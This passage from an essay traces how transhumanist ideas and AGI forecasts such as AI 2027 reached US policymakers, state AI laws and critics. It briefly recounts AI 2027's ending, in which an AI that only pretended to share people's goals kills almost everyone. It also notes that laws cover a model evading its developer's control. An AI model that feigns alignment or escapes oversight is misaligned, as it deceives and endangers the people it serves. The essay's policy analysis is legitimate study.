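They gave two main reasons. First, they agreed with what they called the consensus of private-sector experts that AGI was at least decades away. Second, they argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified. Either way, it should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities. In a footnote, they doubted the intelligence explosion that Good predicted, adding that machine intelligence might keep improving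 gradually even after it surpassed human intelligence.

The second reason depends on the first more than the council admitted. Work on today's problems may be the best preparation for superintelligence if it is fifty years away. But if it is ten years away, a government might also want to test new systems for dangerous abilities, limit who can build them or negotiate with other countries, and protecting privacy is a poor substitute for any of these measures.

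In a 2016 covering letter, the president's science adviser and chief technology officer called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years. The forecast runs until 2036, so it hasn't failed, but its timing has become harder to defend because AI has progressed far more in the first ten years than a reader of the letter would have expected.

People worried about advanced AI reacted very differently to the report. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising", because officials had acknowledged the debate and recommended research on longer-term capabilities. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, was scornful. He thought AI should be compared with the first appearance of life or the evolution of the human brain, not with mobile phones. He suspected the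 officials knew this and didn't want to alarm the public, but it would take drafts or emails to show that.

In an interview quoted in Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI*, President Barack Obama said that most people weren't "worrying about singularity" but about whether a machine would take their job.

The singularity therefore reached the second level in 2016, when officials discussed it by name in an important document but explicitly refused to make it a premise. The recommendation on long-term research might reflect further transhumanist influence, and MIRI had reason to hope so. But many AI researchers without transhumanist ties were calling for safety research by then, and the officials could have got the idea from them. Enhancement, which had been prominent in 2002, had little to do with the council's judgment on superintelligence.

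### Transhumanists on the ballot

Some transhumanists ran for office themselves. The first to succeed was Natasha Vita-More, who was elected in 1992 as a Green Party councilperson for a district of Los Angeles on a transhumanist platform. She left after a year, complaining that the party was "too neurotically geared toward environmentalism".

Organised parties came about twenty years later. Activists founded the Alianza Futurista in Spain in 2013 and wrote transhumanist aims into its statutes. In Russia, the businessman Dmitry Itskov started the 2045 Initiative, which aims to transfer people's personalities to artificial bodies, and proposed a party called Evolution 2045. Kurzweil's date for the singularity is also 2045, but Itskov meant the year as a target for achieving immortality, not as a forecast for a government to plan around.

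Zoltan Istvan, an American journalist and novelist, attracted the most attention. For his 2016 presidential campaign he drove across the United States in a bus made to look like a coffin, to publicise his view that science could defeat death. He was not on the ballot in any state. In 2018 he ran for governor of California as a Libertarian and got about 14,000 votes in the primary, or 0.2 percent. He then challenged Donald Trump for the 2020 Republican nomination and won no delegates. In 2025 he announced another run for governor, as a Democrat.

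Istvan campaigned mainly for longer lives and more spending on science, so his results are weak evidence of what voters thought of the singularity. They are also a poor measure of support for life extension, because hardly anyone votes for a candidate with no chance of winning. Other small movements have influenced policy when a larger party took up their proposals, but there is no good evidence that one took up Istvan's. The US Transhumanist Party, which he founded, claimed 880 members in November 2019.

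## Policy since 2017 and the use of AGI forecasts

In 2016 the White House set aside the question of superintelligence, partly because it believed AGI was decades away. Many forecasters now expect AGI within a few years, and an American vice president has read at least one of their forecasts. The effect of these forecasts on officials is evidence of transhumanism's influence only if the forecasts are connected to the movement.

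### Whether *AI 2027* descends from Kurzweil's 2045

The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival. OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, and by December 2027 it has a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, and in 2030 an AI that only pretended to share people's goals kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, OpenBrain slows down long enough to build a trustworthy AI, and people live in comfort while a small committee of executives and officials controls the machines.

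| | Kurzweil, 2005 | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | An inventor who later co-founded Singularity University | A former OpenAI researcher, a leading forecaster, a former MIRI researcher, a computer science student and a blogger |
| Dated event | Change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, in 2045 | AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, in December 2027 |
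| Method | Extrapolating the price of computing | Extrapolating several trends through 2026, then estimating how much AI speeds up AI research |
| Future for people | Merging with machines | Extinction, or comfort that depends on machines |
| Aim | Convincing readers that a hopeful transformation is near | Accurate prediction and public debate |

The two dates are for different events. Torres makes a similar point about a *New York Times* profile that described Kurzweil's singularity as the moment when AI surpasses the human brain. Kurzweil dates human-level AI to 2029, which is much closer to the years in *AI 2027*.

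The methods also differ. For each stage after 2026, Kokotajlo's team estimated how long human researchers would need to reach the next one, then shortened that time to account for AI's help. At ten times the speed, work that would take people two years takes about ten weeks. But the team thought that better algorithms accounted for only about half of normal progress, and more computing power for the rest. If AI speeds up progress in algorithms tenfold and computing power grows at its usual rate, overall progress is about 5.5 times as fast as normal, which the team gave as about five.

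They also allowed for the possibility that improvements run out, which is the main weakness in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. If ordinary research would reach its limits in five to ten years, research at 100 times the speed would reach them in 18 to 37 days, so the explosion would be brief but could still be large.

The date was less firm than the title suggests. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the story's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, 2027 was still their most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. Someone can give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2028. Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025) that he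 was now guessing 2028.

There is a good case for calling *AI 2027* a descendant of transhumanism. One team member, Thomas Larsen, did research at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, and another, Scott Alexander, is a prominent Rationalist. The plot is an intelligence explosion, and some old transhumanist hopes appear near the end. In one ending, after humanity's extinction, robots scan the victims' brains for "future study or revival", and a footnote adds that arguably only a few people actually died. This makes sense only if a copy of someone's brain could be the same person. In the happier ending, people settle the solar system, and governments have to decide whether anyone may upload their brain and make unlimited copies. The team refers readers interested in the long run to Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*. Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, recommends reading the scenario both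 as a forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to convert readers to "millenarian thought".

The case against is that nobody in the story has to become posthuman, and the team doesn't ask anyone to want it. They wrote that neither ending was a recommendation. Kokotajlo told Douthat that the idea of merging with AI was "not particularly common" in the field. He thought a far more common hope was that superintelligences would run everything while people enjoyed the wealth. He also said he would like to build a utopia and take it to the stars, but his forecast doesn't depend on that wish. Removing the brain scans, uploading and space settlements from the story wouldn't change the December 2027 date, which depends on how fast AI research goes.

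*AI 2027* therefore descends from the transhumanist movement through its people and its central argument, although I. J. Good first made that argument decades before the movement existed. Its date, however, is an AGI forecast that even someone strongly opposed to human enhancement could accept.

### The vice president who read it

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Douthat in an interview that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

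This proves the first level of influence, since Vance confirmed that he knew of the forecast and gained nothing by saying so. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the team's later work, say that millions of people, including Vance, read *AI 2027*. The number of readers is harder to check than Vance's own statement. He made that statement in a newspaper interview, so it doesn't meet the second level.

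There is little sign that *AI 2027* changed Vance's policy. Scott Nover reported for GZERO Media in July 2024 that Vance favoured lighter regulation of AI and had called technology companies' focus on existential risk a lobbying tactic. According to Fortune (2025), he was already a vocal critic of European technology rules in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* appeared. He did take the question of a pause seriously that May, which may be a small change from calling such fears a tactic.

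The story can also be read as a warning about China. Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models, and the fear of losing the race drives most of the bad decisions. A reader already worried about China could easily finish it more opposed to a pause. The happier ending is also flattering to a sitting vice president, who wins the 2028 election after campaigning on his record of stopping OpenBrain from creating dangerous superintelligence.

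### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, before *AI 2027* was published, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, issued its recommendations. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the first of the 32 was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, and wanted the Pentagon to give the project priority.

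The recommendation uses AGI as a premise, which is the third level. A programme to acquire AGI makes sense only if AGI is possible, and a race makes little sense unless AGI is fairly near. But the recommendation gives no predicted year, and it has no legal force because the commission can only advise.

The commission's reasoning owed more to rivalry with China than to transhumanist hopes. Reuters quoted Jacob Helberg, a commission member, as arguing that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which Peter Thiel co-founded. That connection to Thiel is evidence only of contact and does not show that transhumanism led to the recommendation. By 2024 anyone who followed the AI business would have known the term AGI from OpenAI, without any contact with transhumanists.

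The premise of a race is also disputed. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Douthat that it was hard to speak of a race when the two countries had such different goals for AI (*China's Not the Problem. We Are*, 2026). If he is right, the case for the programme is weak even if AGI is close.

### Fellows and advisers

Advisers can bring a forecast into government without any official citing it. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had also given MIRI millions of dollars. Critics feared that the fellows would draw legislators' attention away from present harms and toward distant catastrophes.

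The fellowships gave fellows access to congressional offices, and they make it very likely that some staff there know about AGI forecasts. They don't show that a fellow put a forecast into a bill, or that a legislator would have acted differently without one. Members of Congress choose their fellows, so an office that accepts a fellow worried about AI may already have shared that worry. Technology companies also paid for access. In December 2023 Bordelon reported in Politico that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others were helping to fund a separate group of congressional AI fellows.

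Larsen, a member of the *AI 2027* team, had a more direct route to policymakers through the Center for AI Policy, which he founded. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the center as advising policymakers in both parties. Alexander, who wrote that post, is Larsen's co-author and a fellow advocate, so meeting records would be better evidence.

### Trump's autumn of 2026

On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. But three weeks later he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge.

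In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

The task force's name shows that the idea of superintelligence had reached the president, which is the first level. It does not reach the second, because using a familiar term without naming a source is not a citation. Transhumanists did much to spread the term, but Trump could have picked it up from the AI companies. *AI 2027* quotes Sam Altman as aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word".

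The statements also make it hard to credit any forecast with changing the president's mind. One could quote the October announcement to argue that Trump plans for superintelligence, or the remark about a hoax to argue that he does not. The task force's founding order and budget would be better evidence than either statement.

### What the state laws depend on

As early as 2018, California's legislators passed a resolution supporting the Asilomar AI Principles, a list drawn up at a conference the year before. One principle is that superintelligence should benefit all humanity, not one state or organisation. This endorsement is at the second level, but the resolution had no legal force and the principles give no date for superintelligence.

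The state's binding law on advanced AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It works by thresholds:

- **Computing power.** A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.
- **Revenue.** The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.
- **Harm.** A "catastrophic risk" is one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

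The law covers incidents such as help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. Its dates are deadlines, such as one for yearly advice on whether to update its definitions, and it contains no prediction of when AGI will arrive.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In Illinois, large developers will need annual independent audits from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Both sets of duties would make sense regardless of when, or whether, AGI arrives.

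A threshold lets legislators prepare without agreeing on a forecast, since the law applies whenever a company crosses it. But a threshold based on computing power can become outdated. If better algorithms supply about half of AI progress, as *AI 2027* estimated, developers can reach the same capability with less computing power each year. A fixed threshold would then miss increasingly capable models unless legislators revised it.

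The laws do contain one idea that transhumanists discussed early, that people might lose control of an AI. California's law, SB 53, includes it as one danger among several and would still work without it. Groups worried about this danger helped put the subject on the legislature's agenda. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024, and SB 53 has no such requirement.

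### Records that could show a decisive effect

To prove the fourth level for any of these cases, historians would need documents from before and after the officials learned of the forecast. For Vance, these would be his AI briefing papers from early 2025. For the commission, drafts of its recommendation would show who proposed AGI as the goal and whether the members had first considered a broader programme. The state legislatures' bill files could show whether anyone chose a threshold or deadline because of a predicted date.

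Forecasters also revise their dates, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did in early 2026, and these revisions can be used to test whether forecasts influence policy. If an agency brought a programme forward soon after a revision and officials cited the new forecast in a memo as the reason, that would be very strong evidence of influence. If the agency's plans stayed the same however far the date moved, the forecast probably had no real influence on them.

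### The same forecast for opposite policies

Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, now uses short timelines to argue for tight controls. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which superintelligence is due in 2030 but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it by ten years. The team presented the scenario as a recommendation, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls it "a wish list". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team wants a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries develop AI slowly and in the open. Kokotajlo wants companies to share everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work.

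OpenAI used the prospect of AGI to ask the federal government to protect AI companies from differing state laws. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, the company wrote that America's AI sector was approaching AGI and that China was determined to overtake it by 2030. The 2030 date was for Chinese leadership in AI, but the urgency came partly from AGI.

The same AGI forecast can support opposite policies. Someone who expects AGI soon has a reason to build it first if they think it can be controlled, or to stop everyone from building it if they don't. Their choice also depends on whether they think China would keep an agreement. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promises of AGI make regulation look obsolete and put private companies in charge of the future. That fits OpenAI's request fairly well, but not *AI 2040*, in which two governments take more control than any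 state law gives them.

The team's two scenarios also show that prediction and advocacy are hard to separate. The team says it aimed only for accuracy in *AI 2027*, but it hoped the scenario would help people "steer toward positive futures". In an interview, Jasmine Sun and Kokotajlo discussed scenarios as a method for both truth-seeking and advocacy. A forecaster who wants to prevent a disaster has a reason to describe it vividly, and a vivid story can seem more probable than it is. Publishing the recommendation separately helps because readers can reject it and still check the forecast.

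### Unexamined beliefs and measured progress

Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, argues that officials have absorbed the conclusions of a belief system without examining their origins. She calls this belief system the "AI cult", and it is close to the worldview Gebru and Torres call TESCREAL. She says politicians and journalists treat it as settled that AI is the most transformative technology of all time and that people can only adapt to it. They avoid the stranger beliefs behind this, such as uploading minds or replacing humanity with a "worthy successor", because these seem too bizarre to discuss in Washington or Brussels. Maréchal admits that she also dismissed such ideas until 2025.

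The example of the US-China commission gives her argument some support, because it made AGI its top priority and critics complained that it offered little evidence that a crash programme was needed. Her best objection is to the claim that people can only adapt. No test of what a model can do shows that governments have to accept it, and the state laws are a modest example of governments setting conditions.

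But her description of the beliefs is too broad. She writes that AGI means beings that are "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent". The commission's definition requires none of these, and *AI 2027* notes in a footnote that even its superintelligence isn't omniscient. Kokotajlo told Douthat that whether such systems would be conscious was a question for philosophers. Officials who accept the milder claim don't necessarily accept the rest. Trump's remark about a hoax also shows that these ideas were far from settled at the top of the US government.

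The main reply to Maréchal is that AI's measured progress gives officials enough reason to plan, whatever they think of the belief system and even if they don't think AGI is likely. Governments prepare for floods that have a one percent chance of happening in any year, and a ten percent chance of AGI within five years would justify at least some preparation. This is a good argument for monitoring and testing AI, but a much weaker one for a Manhattan Project, which makes sense only if officials also believe that coming second would be disastrous.

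### "Transhumanism" as an opponents' word

Politicians and executives who talk about AGI rarely call themselves transhumanists, but their opponents often use the word. Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. RealClearBooks' *To Dwell in Possibility* (2026) introduces an interview with one of his advisers, Father Antonio Spadaro, by describing the pope's "philosophical challenge to Silicon Valley transhumanism". Here the word means a view of human dignity that the church rejects, and it implies no date for AGI's arrival. The pope's practical demands also concern nearer dangers. Merchant, Rennan and Nawaz reported for PBS that he wanted AI to be "disarmed" and regulated to protect people from war and economic upheaval.

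American populists use the word even more broadly. Steve Bannon's programme *War Room* has had a "transhumanism editor", Joe Allen, whose book *Dark Aeon* (2023) presents AI, brain implants and genetic engineering as parts of one project to merge people with machines. A politician who learned the word from Allen might apply it to any technology executive, including those who reject human enhancement.

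Opposition of this kind can still affect policy. If a legislator voted for an AI law to stop transhumanism, the movement would have influenced that vote, though not in the way its members hoped. Committee speeches and letters from voters would show how often this happens.
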